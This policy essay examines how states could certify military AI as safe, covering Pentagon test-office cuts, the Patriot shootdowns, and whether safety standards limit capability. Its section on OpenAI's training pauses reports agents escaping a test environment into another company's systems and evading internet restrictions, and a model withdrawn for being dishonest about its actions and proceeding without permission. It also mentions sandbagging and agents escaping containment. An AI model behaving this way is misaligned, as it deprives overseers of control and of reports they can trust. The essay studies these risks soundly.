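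Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before troops receive them. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explains that this review is not a ban and does not require a human "in the loop". Cyber weapons are exempt, and so are some systems that shoot down incoming missiles under an operator's supervision. Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that high-level officials can waive the review "in cases of urgent military need".

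Foreign governments can read this procedure, but they cannot tell how often the Pentagon uses it. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that the department had not yet required any weapon to go through the senior review. Either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or officials had granted waivers. In *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, the department presented the 2023 revision as a sign of its commitment to being "a transparent global leader". Later that year the department told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. The United States could therefore truthfully certify that all its autonomous weapons complied with the directive even if none had ever undergone the review.

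Testing provides the other evidence. In developmental tests, engineers check whether a weapon meets its specifications. In operational tests, ordinary troops use it in realistic conditions to see whether it will be useful in combat. Since the 1980s, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation has overseen the operational tests of major weapons and reported on them to the defence secretary and Congress. According to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025), the testing office was created because of concerns that the armed services tested weapons inadequately and that Congress lacked the information it needed. The testing office cannot cancel a weapon, but by law a major programme may not enter full production until the office has reported on its tests.

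### Fewer testers and a faster timetable

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the Pentagon's independent test office. The office had 94 staff, a defence official told DefenseScoop, and the order left it with 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. The order also ended the office's authority to hire contractors, who had filled gaps in its expertise, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025) reported that Hegseth said the change would save $300 million a year and that an internal review had found redundant work that slowed weapons delivery.

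The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but left the testing office less able to oversee the 173 programmes on its list. Some staff now covered types of weapon they did not know well. They told the auditors that the loss of expertise made it more likely that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. They also feared that the armed services might use a faster purchasing route to avoid some tests. These staff had an obvious interest in criticising the cuts, but the GAO also concluded that the cuts limited how widely and deeply the testing office could check.

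In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Pentagon, adopted an AI strategy that prioritises speed. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He listed testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers", and he wanted the latest commercial AI models in use within 30 days of their public release. A new board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. It could perhaps waive the senior review of autonomous weapons, which comes from a departmental directive, but not the operational tests that Congress requires.

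President Trump's June 2026 order on national security AI, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), also calls for faster adoption but gives testing more weight. It requires the national security agencies to rigorously test all the AI they adopt, which must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The order gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires a review of the directive every year. A certificate of compliance with the directive would therefore need to name the edition, because the requirements could change from year to year.

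The Pentagon is also reorganising its drone programmes, and the people responsible for getting drones to troops quickly could end up deciding whether the drones are ready. The Pentagon plans to have a new Autonomous Warfare Command operating by October 2027, and part of its mission is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Until then, a single task force will handle operational testing, training and deployment, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. A Senate bill would create a similar command with its own authority over operational tests.

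### Who gains from a favourable claim

A ministry makes claims about its weapons to several audiences and has a different reason to exaggerate to each. The entries in this table are judgements about likely motives.

| Audience | What overstatement could gain | What exposure could cost | Who could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allies | Joint operations and permission to base the system abroad | Allies keep their forces away from it | Allied crews, accident inquiries |
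| Export customers | Sales, and a lower price per unit at home | Cancelled orders | The customer's own trials, use in war |
| Legislators | Money and fewer restrictions | Hearings, budget cuts, stricter laws | Auditors, testers, whistleblowers |
| Soldiers | Willingness to use the system | Deaths, and distrust of later versions that do work | The soldiers themselves |
| Contractors | Investment and access to their best technology | Withdrawal, lawsuits, protests by staff | Company engineers |
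| Rivals | Calm in a crisis, or deterrence | Disbelief when a later assurance is true | Spies, visible accidents |

American officials made inflated claims about the Patriot, an air-defence missile, to several of these audiences at once. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush visited the factory that makes it and announced that it had intercepted 41 of the 42 Iraqi Scud missiles it had engaged. The Army later reduced its estimate to 70% success in Saudi Arabia and 40% in Israel. In 1992, the GAO found the strongest kind of evidence for a destroyed warhead in only about 9% of engagements. The missile had already become famous by the time the claims were exposed, more than a year after they were made.

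That delay makes it more tempting to overstate safety, because an official who promises good results can win a budget this year, while a failure may come years later under someone else. The officer who runs a weapons programme often moves to another post long before the weapon is used in combat.

Contractors also make claims about their systems. A firm that sells a targeting system knows more about its weaknesses than the buyer does, and the buyer may lack the experts to find them. In GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), some officials at federal agencies said they had difficulty getting technical experts to evaluate AI companies' proposals. A minister who repeats a contractor's inflated figure may sincerely believe it.

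AI developers also want assurances from the armed forces. The January 2026 strategy requires contracts for AI services to allow "any lawful use", so a company that worries about its model choosing targets can no longer rely on its own usage rules and must trust the Pentagon's account of how commanders will control the model. The Pentagon has good reason to make that account as reassuring as possible, and few of the company's engineers will ever see the system in the field.

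Soldiers are the riskiest audience to mislead about a system's safety. A crew that believes a drone will always obey a recall order may send it closer to friendly troops. After one serious accident, the crew may refuse to use even an improved version. An army that wants to win therefore has a strong reason to tell its troops the truth, although the officials promoting the system to Congress may be less swayed by that reason.

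The argument from shared interest does not account for what governments tell other audiences. A ministry may think least about rivals when it praises a new drone, but they read those claims too. A government cannot easily tell Congress that a drone swarm is dependable while giving a rival a more cautious account. Exaggeration meant to win a budget or an export order can therefore end up in a safety report to other states, even if the government has no wish to deceive them.

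### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In 2003, the Patriot air defence system caused accidents that two inquiries examined in detail. The system classifies objects partly by how they fly, and can launch interceptors automatically or with an operator's approval. Programmers wrote its classification rules, so it was not AI that learns from data, but like operators of such AI, its crews had to know when to overrule the machine.

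On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew. The battery had mistaken the aircraft for a missile attacking the battery's radar. On 2 April another battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot.

The Army had assumed that friendly aircraft would identify themselves by answering a coded radio signal, that the software would distinguish aircraft from missiles, and that crews would notice any mistakes. A 2004 British inquiry report found that the Tornado had not answered the signal, probably because its equipment had lost power. The software's criteria for an anti-radar missile were too broad because they covered types from around the world instead of those Iraq was likely to have. The crew fired, having been trained to react quickly and trust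 the system.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had worked poorly in the war, as it had in many earlier training exercises. The board was puzzled that the problem had never received enough support to be fixed properly. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for decades, has traced concerns about how operators would supervise its automation back to the 1980s. The Army therefore had years of warning about parts of the problem.

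The Army seems to have misled itself about the Patriot's safety rather than lied about it. Exercise results that should have changed the crews' training did not, and operators who might have doubted the machine had learned to trust it. The Army gained nothing from false confidence in the system, and allied pilots were flying near the batteries. If it had known the true risk and hidden it, it would probably have kept its aircraft away or told crews to hold their fire.

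Which remedies can work depends on whether officials know their safety claims are false. Punishment deters an official who knows a claim is false but not one who believes it, and it may encourage that official's subordinates to withhold bad news. A rival's inspectors might uncover either kind of false claim, but they would learn little from interviews if everyone they met sincerely believed that the system was safe.

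### What officials told auditors in 2026

Little public evidence compares the claimed and tested performance of current American military AI, partly because many results are secret. Reuters reported in August 2025 that one drone boat had stalled during a Navy trial off California and another had run into it. The public learned of this from a leak, not a Navy statement. The collision does not prove that anyone had exaggerated, since trials are supposed to find such faults.

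A GAO survey published in October 2026 compared the Pentagon's AI policy with its practice. Since 2021 the Pentagon has said it follows six principles for responsible AI, which stress oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. The auditors questioned one official from each of ten projects, some of which were meant to identify targets automatically. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the principles. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems continuously after deployment, and six had identified risks in operational use.

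The survey covers ten of more than 300 projects, some at an early stage, so it cannot show how common these problems are. Most of the teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles. Identifying risks is also a good sign, since a team that finds none may not have looked. But a foreign government that read only the six principles would get an overly favourable idea of how the Pentagon builds AI.

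Statements about human control show a similar gap. In June 2026 a Pentagon official said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that two months earlier the military had approved an unpublished doctrine that envisions AI starting actions while humans monitor it. The two need not conflict, because the doctrine describes the future, but an ally would be wrong to treat the official's statement as a lasting commitment.

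### How accurate test results can mislead

A ministry can give a false impression of a system's safety without falsifying a test. The June 2026 presidential order defines reliability as performing without failure "under given conditions", so whether a system counts as reliable depends heavily on who chooses the conditions. A drone that recognises tanks in clear desert weather may fail in a snowy forest, and a report on the desert trial would still be accurate.

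Another Patriot accident shows how much an unstated condition can matter. The system's clock had a small rounding error that grew the longer the system ran. In February 1991, Army officials knew from Israeli data that long running times made the radar look in the wrong place, but they assumed that no other crews ran the system for that long. A battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia had been running for about 100 hours when it failed to engage a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers, the day before corrected software arrived.

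Choosing which trials to report can also mislead. Suppose that a drone obeys a recall order 80% of the time and its programme office runs six series of ten trials. The office has about an even chance of getting at least one series in which the drone obeys every time. If it publishes only that series, readers will see a perfect record. Asking ministries to register their trials in advance and report every result would make this harder, as similar rules do in medical research.

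After a software update, the version in use may not be the one that passed testing. If an operational test takes three months and the supplier releases a new model every two months, the tested model will be out of date before the results arrive. The Pentagon's directive has long required new tests after changes, to check that safety features still work, but the 30-day target for adopting new models leaves little time to retest.

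Hegseth's September 2026 order on counter-drone weapons shows how officials might avoid a retest. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the armed services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a "material change" creates new risk. They must also accept test results from other parts of government. These rules make sense for an unaltered radio jammer. But even a small update to software that learns from data can change its behaviour in ways its developers did not expect, so officials may not know whether a change is material until they have tested it. Hegseth issued a corrected version of the order in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

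Rare failures are the hardest to test for. The Defense Science Board estimated that coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 missions in the 2003 war, so two shootdowns amount to about one per 20,000 missions. If every mission carried the same risk, a trial with 500 friendly flights would have had about a 98% chance of finding nothing wrong, and the Army could have reported a perfect safety record in good faith. Even 500 flights without an accident show only that the risk is below about 0.6% per flight, with 95% confidence. At that rate, 41,000 missions could still result in nearly 250 shootdowns.

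Combat use may not reveal such risks in time. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports that the leaders of the Pentagon's drone reorganisation promise that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper" and that competitions, exercises and combat performance will decide which ones survive. This is a good way to find drones that miss their targets, because those failures are frequent and obvious. But a drone that attacks the wrong side once in 20,000 flights may look like a success until a large war, when such failures matter most.

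### Checks that keep the secrets at home

Independent testers can study classified records without showing them to a foreign government. They can catch officials who lie and correct those who are mistaken. But testers need enough staff as well as independence. The American test office kept its legal duties after 2025 but lost about half its staff. A certificate should therefore state how many testers there were and how many programmes they examined.

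Testers also need to be involved early. The GAO found that the Pentagon's general testing policies did not fully reflect good practice, such as involving testers from the start and testing repeatedly as a design develops. The policies for buying software came closer than those for major weapons. This difference could matter a great deal for an AI weapon, because a bad choice of training data may be expensive to correct late in a project.

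Legislative auditors have the advantage of not working for the defence secretary. The GAO can question officials, read secret documents and publish its findings without revealing any weapon's weaknesses, but it cannot make the Pentagon act. The October 2026 survey also covered the group that helps staff apply the AI principles. That group was authorised to hire ten people but had only three in February. The Pentagon agreed to address the shortage and had done nothing by 22 October, though that was only eight days after the report came out. Congress could apply more pressure because it controls the Pentagon's budget. It already requires a yearly report on the lethal autonomous weapons that the Pentagon approves and deploys.

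Reports of accidents and near misses could reveal failures that testing did not find. In American civil aviation, pilots can report mistakes confidentially to a NASA-run system, and those who report promptly usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation. An armed force could run a secret version outside the chain of command, so that a drone operator would not have to report a fault to the officer who had praised the drone. Investigators would need to know exactly which software was running. The Pentagon's new rules on AI-assisted programming require teams to record the models, versions and important datasets they use, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Those rules apply to how programmers write software, but a similar record for AI in weapons would help investigators.

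A simpler change would be to make approval as demanding as rejection. Under the September counter-drone order, an official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force. If officials who approved a weapon also had to sign a statement of which tests it had skipped and which failures remained, a later inquiry could establish what they knew. This might delay a weapon that soldiers urgently need, which is a serious drawback when enemy drones are killing them, but a short form would limit the delay.

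These checks do more to make a government's own information accurate than to convince its rivals. A Chinese official cannot read the classified test results and may suspect that American auditors are on the same side as the programmes they audit. Published criticism is more persuasive than praise, because a government trying to deceive its rivals would be unlikely to announce that its test office was short of staff. But publishing criticism involves the transparency–security trade-off, since rivals can also learn from it where American weapons may be weak.

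## Whether preventing loss of control of advanced AI also limits capability

A state that tests its AI honestly may be unable to show that some of its systems are safe. If certification requires proof of safety, the state has to leave those systems unused, so its promise about safety also limits its capability. Safety work can also help a rival build stronger systems, and a report on how a state controls a dangerous system can reveal how dangerous the system is. Each of these problems weakens the argument that rival states share an interest in safety, because that argument assumes a state can keep its AI safe without giving up any advantage.

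The companies that build the most capable AI models faced several of these problems in 2026. Armed forces use such models, and the Pentagon wants each new one within 30 days of its public release, so it has to wait when a company holds a model back. The comparison between companies and states is imperfect, because a company that slows down may lose customers, while a state may fear losing a war.

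### How a safety standard becomes a limit

Suppose a regulator grades AI systems by the damage they could do if they escaped their operators' control during a mission. The regulator accepts an average loss of $1,000 per mission and wants 95% confidence that a system meets this standard. If a system never escapes in a series of trials, testers can be 95% confident that its chance of escaping is below about 3 divided by the number of trials.

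| Level | Possible damage | Highest acceptable chance of escape per mission | Trials needed without an escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 2 | $10 million | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 3 | $100 million | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 4 | $1 billion | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million |

A developer that can run only 60,000 realistic trials can certify a level 2 system but not a level 3 one, even if the level 3 system is safe. The developer therefore has to stop at level 2, although the regulator never set a maximum level. With five times as many trials, the developer could go on to level 3.

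More capable systems may also be harder to test. If a level 3 system is so complicated that testers notice only one escape in ten, they need 3 million trials instead of 300,000. This is a realistic worry. OpenAI found that its models became harder to monitor as they grew more capable, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

Instead of relying on trials alone, developers can write a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Suppose the level 3 system runs inside a sealed computing environment that stops nine out of ten escape attempts. If testers can see every attempt, the developer needs only 30,000 trials without an escape attempt, plus evidence that the seal works. But a more capable system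 may also be better at breaking the seal.

Under the earlier test for sorting rules, the regulator's standard counts as safety practice up to level 2 and as restraint above it, at least until testing improves. The Convention on Nuclear Safety places a similar limit on the owner of a reactor that nobody can make acceptably safe. Unlike a cap on training compute, which is fixed in advance, the regulator's limit changes with safety research.

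### OpenAI's training pauses

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains a rule of this kind. It sets two capability thresholds, levels of AI ability at which stricter safeguards become necessary. A system with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm worse, and needs adequate safeguards before deployment. One with Critical capability could open new routes, and needs safeguards during development as well. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of company policies by an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes similar conditions for halting development when safeguards fall short.

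In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that its upcoming model, Astra, might have Critical capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both developments as signs of growing risk.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model earns rewards for good results. OpenAI also put its largest planned run on hold while it isolated its research systems more tightly and expanded its monitoring. The higher standards caused significant costs and delays, and monitoring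 added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered.

These events fit the threshold model fairly well. Evidence of greater capability raised the level of assurance OpenAI needed, and the escape showed that its existing safeguards gave less assurance than the company had thought. The limit on Astra ended in September, when OpenAI released the model.

Later that month, another agent got past OpenAI's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI again paused training and evaluation, this time of its most capable models. It later said the pause had come at a "real competitive cost" and that it was making such decisions without knowing whether rival companies followed comparable standards.

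OpenAI also scrapped the release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, it did so because the model, in tests, was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about which actions it had taken and would push ahead with a task without asking for permission. OpenAI hopes to train future models from the same base.

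This case is weaker evidence of a cap. GPT-6 Astra had already met OpenAI's standard for release, so the problem may have been with this particular model rather than its level of capability. The case resembles the earlier example of a drone grounded for repairs. Even so, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that the company's new safety requirements slow its releases.

Most of the evidence for these accounts comes from OpenAI, which benefits from looking careful, so its admissions that agents escaped are more credible than its assurances that the new safeguards work.

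### Safety cases before training continues

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already discussed applying safety cases to development as well as deployment.

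When a rule applies matters a great deal for military AI. If it applies only at deployment, a state can build a powerful model, keep it in reserve and start using it uncertified in a crisis. A rule that applies during training can prevent the state from building the model.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". It concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings unexpected complexity. Evidence of safety may therefore become harder to produce as developers need more of it.

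Scher and Thiergart suggest that an ideal agreement might restrict dangerous AI development by requiring international approval of a safety case. They think AI safety is currently too poorly understood to say much about how this would work, and use a compute threshold instead. A threshold is easier to define, but it could block a safe model and allow a dangerous one.

### Whether developers keep a standard that costs them

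A developer that cannot meet its own safety standard can wait for better safeguards or weaken the standard. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, weakened its standard in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided the overall level of risk does not increase. Such exceptions make sense if a company's caution would only let a less careful rival get ahead. But they make companies most likely to relax the standard when competition is closest, which is also when a state would most want its rival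 to keep it.

States would also have more reason to lie about a standard that limits their capability than about one that only requires effort. If an honest report means giving up a system, a state that lies keeps the system's whole military advantage, minus the harm it expects from running the system unsafely. Its incentive to lie is then similar to the incentive to break a weapons limit in secret.

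Anthropic slowed down later in the year, though no public promise required it to. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that it postponed pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model. Anthropic said it wanted to improve security and alignment, which is how closely the model's behaviour matches its developers' intentions, and that no safety incident had caused the delay. Smaller-scale research continued.

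Anthropic is also testing a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model in research to make later models more capable. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post by Tech Trenches, objects that outsiders cannot check any of this. Anthropic is the only source for both the old training date and the new one, and it decides which research counts as safety work and is exempt from the wait. The critic still believes the company delayed something, because its share prospectus mentioned a delay and a false statement there carries legal risk. A defence ministry would face no comparable risk for a false statement to a foreign government.

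On 30 November the heads of both companies proposed common standards. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants authorities to be able to stop the training or deployment of a model whose safeguards do not match its capability, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). This would turn the threshold model into law. A company could then no longer relax the standard because a domestic competitor had ignored it, but no higher authority could bind rival states in the same way.

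*OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) describes a proposal that would require developers to show sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI also wants to limit how far AI may surpass human abilities, even if it is perfectly aligned. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes OpenAI's reason: "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control." If OpenAI is right, some systems would remain off limits even after they passed every alignment test. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and human abilities grow.

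A limit on capability might slow the research needed to lift it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out this argument for racing to build AI, although they oppose the race. Researchers may need to study powerful systems because findings from weaker ones may not carry over, and powerful systems could also help with the research. OpenAI and Anthropic partly avoided this problem by continuing smaller-scale work during their delays. It is still uncertain whether researchers can learn enough about large models from small ones.

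### Safety research that also makes AI stronger

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) describes several ways that help with AI safety could strengthen a rival. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, can make the model follow whatever values its owner prefers. Developers can use a test of a model's skill at cyberattacks to train that skill. Interpretability research, which studies how models work inside, has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs. Such designs would particularly help Chinese developers, who have fewer advanced chips.

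RAND therefore thinks the United States may do better to discuss risk management and incident reporting with China than to cooperate on technical work. It acknowledges that Chinese researchers would probably make most of the same discoveries eventually, but thinks a lead of even a few months could matter.

In *Time to Act*, Wallin and Reddie (2023) are more optimistic. They call performance and safety "two different research streams" and note that AI companies readily publish safety research while guarding their model designs and training data. They think a method for testing a neural network (software that learns patterns from examples) can often be separated from the methods that made the network capable. The same test may work for a medical device and for software that analyses intelligence.

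Wallin and Reddie have a good point about tests, but the companies' behaviour is weaker evidence than it seems. A company can publish safety research that helps its competitors if it expects the benefits to outweigh that help. Wallin and Reddie also concede that work on safety and capability often overlaps, and in a weapon the overlap may be large.

In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) consider each area separately and ask whether cooperating on it would advance AI everywhere, give a rival a particular advantage, expose sensitive information or create an opportunity for sabotage.

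| Area | Example | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much compute a training run used | Inspectors may learn about hardware, or a partner may hide a way to fake compliance |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | States may push for standards that favour their own industries |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster for safety research | A partner may misuse the computing power or tamper with the software |
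| Evaluations | Joint tests of dangerous abilities | The tests may reveal secrets or ways to improve a model |

The paper argues that verification and protocols are easier areas for cooperation than infrastructure and evaluations, though it does not rule out the harder ones. For example, rivals could, without revealing military secrets, work together on testing whether models produce false or biased content. To make sabotage less likely, they could develop verification tools in public and pay people who find flaws. The paper assesses the risks of cooperation, not how much safety each area would gain.

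Protocols have low risks largely because they codify what all the parties already know, which also means they may not teach a rival much about safety. A common definition of an incident would still help two militaries agree on what to report, even if neither learned a new way to prevent incidents.

### Reports that reveal what a system can do

If a safety standard gets stricter as models become more capable, someone has to measure their capability. METR notes that developers' policies include evaluations that try to bring out a model's full abilities. Without them, a developer might underestimate the danger and apply safeguards that are too weak. OpenAI also studies "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs below its ability.

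These evaluations can expose or even improve the abilities they measure. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a language model to "think step by step", which greatly improved its performance on many tasks. A tester who uses such a technique to discover what a model can do has also found a way to make the model more useful. A numerical score for a dangerous ability would also give a rival a target to work towards.

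OpenAI's 2025 framework provides for a capabilities report and a safeguards report with each new model. A military cyber unit would have trouble publishing either. The first might show which kinds of network its AI agent could break into, and the second might help an enemy disable the agent. The unit would probably leave out the details that foreign readers most needed to judge the agent's safety.

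Safeguards can reveal a model's capability even if the capabilities report is kept secret. When OpenAI decided in August that Astra might have reached the Critical level, it extended its monitoring to all use of the model with tools. Anyone who saw that change could have guessed the reason. A state could hide such changes by applying its strictest safeguards to every model, but it would then spend resources on protection that its weaker models did not need.

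Secure testing could limit what the parties learn. Scher and Thiergart suggest running evaluations in a protected part of a chip that accepts only code both sides have approved and shows neither side the other's data. The parties would still need to know that they were testing the right model and that the tests were effective. Current chips may also be unable to resist attack by a determined state.

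Even with a perfect method that certified only that a model's safeguards matched its capability, a missing certificate would sometimes reveal information. If a state certified every new model for five years and then stopped, its rivals might conclude that it had built a model it could not yet control, and prepare for the worst. The state could withhold a certificate more safely if it had never promised one for every model.

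Developers are sometimes willing to disclose information about their systems to establish a common standard. OpenAI proposed basing capability thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and published its own progress on this measure even though the information is commercially sensitive. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that outsiders cannot verify the figures. OpenAI's chief scientist has also acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI therefore revealed some information about its capability, but competitors cannot reliably compare it with their own.

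### What a state can report without giving much away

The best case for separating safety from capability rests on practices that apply similarly to many systems, such as incident reporting. In March 2022 an Indian missile landed in Pakistan, and India described the launch as an accident. A state can report an accident without explaining how the weapon works. Wallin and Reddie propose borrowing from the IAEA's system for urgent notifications, which has more than 1,000 users in over 150 countries. They add that an incident report can warn others whose systems might fail in the same way. For military AI, this second use is riskier, because describing the fault could also show an enemy how to trigger it.

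Access control, meaning rules on who can use or copy a model, is also relatively easy to separate. A state has its own reasons to prevent theft of its models, so it has little to gain by pretending to guard them. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that states could agree on general standards for protecting a model's weights while keeping their security measures secret. An outsider could then learn which standard a state claimed to meet, but not whether a particular data centre met it.

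States could also describe how humans authorise risky steps. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that OpenAI's guidelines would have several senior managers review each safety case, and any of them could veto the training run. A defence ministry could report a similar rule for giving an AI system access to weapons or networks, without revealing what the system could do. OpenAI also wants training to stop automatically if nobody responds to a serious alert in time. Such a rule would be riskier in combat, because if an enemy attack kept the supervisors from responding, it might switch off a system defending their network.

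Test methods can often be shared without sharing test results. Two armies could agree to test every drone with its radio link jammed and its position signal falsified, without disclosing how their drones performed. Such an agreement would be less informative for a system with dangerous abilities that nobody had anticipated, because testers would not know which methods to include.

All of these measures add expense, as OpenAI's monitoring costs show, but an army that pays for 20% more computing power can still field the same system. Requiring a safety case can limit capability, because an army that cannot complete one may have to do without the system.

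### From narrow software to general agents

How far safety can be separated from capability depends on what the system can do and what it can reach. The entries below are rough judgements.

| System | How well trials can cover its uses | Whether a safety standard is likely to limit it | What a detailed report might reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that recognises vehicles in images | Well, in known conditions | Rarely | Weather or camouflage that defeats it |
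| Drone with a fixed set of missions | Fairly well | Mainly if operators must be able to recall it at all times | Its weaknesses under jamming |
| General model that summarises intelligence | Only in part | Less often if people check its work | What analysts use it for |
| General agent that runs code on networks | Poorly | Often, with present safeguards | Which defences it can break |

The case for separating safety certification from limits on capability is strong for narrow military software. A program that only labels vehicles in images cannot copy itself to another computer or attack a network on its own. Its errors can still kill people if a weapon acts on the labels, but testers know what kind of errors to look for. Most of what its developers learn about testing also applies to ordinary image software, so sharing it reveals little. The state may hide the test results because they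 expose weaknesses, but the results don't reveal an ability that the state meant to keep secret.

A general model that only writes summaries falls in between. Its operators can limit the damage it could do by denying it access to other systems and having people check its sources. This protection weakens if analysts trust the model too readily, as the Patriot crews trusted their system. If the army then restores the checks, it could lose much of the benefit of speed.

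Preventing loss of control is most likely to limit capability in general agents that can write code, use tools and act for hours without supervision. The skills that help such an agent break into an enemy's network could also help it escape its own. Stronger containment may allow an army to use the agent, but the army must test that containment against the agent's best efforts to escape, and the results would be among its most closely guarded secrets. A promise to field only agents that the state can show to be under control may therefore keep it from fielding its most capable ones.

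Military systems can also move along this range after certification. If an army connects its vehicle-recognition software to a general agent that chooses where to send drones, the software's old test results are weak evidence of how the combined system will behave. A useful certificate would therefore list the tools, weapons and networks the system can reach, and would lapse when the army gives the system access to more.

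## Safety standards or a ban for autonomous weapons

Certifying an autonomous weapon as safe could make it more acceptable. A government criticised for fielding drones that choose their own targets could answer that the drones had passed every test, and people might stop asking whether anyone should field them. This objection to certification applies even if every safety report is honest. It matters most in the UN talks on autonomous weapons, where states must decide whether to ban some systems, set standards, or do both.

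### The UN talks and the consensus rule

States hold these talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty against weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its rules on particular weapons are in separate protocols. The existing protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). Members set up a formal group of experts on autonomous weapons in 2016 (Digital Watch, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*).

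The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision. Members have not agreed on a new restriction on any weapon since the mine rules of 1996, though in 2003 they added a protocol on clearing unexploded munitions. One advantage of the consensus rule is that any new restriction would need the acceptance of the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel, which are all members, and so would cover several of the armies most likely to use autonomous weapons.

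Much of the discussion has followed a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The first tier of GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's December draft, prohibits the use of weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, or whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as the law of war requires. The second tier calls for human control, legal reviews, realistic testing, training and investigation of incidents.

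The first tier adds little to the law of war, which already forbids attacks that an army cannot direct at a military target. A state could accept the whole tier without giving up any weapon it may lawfully use today. Downs and colleagues warned about this kind of undemanding agreement.

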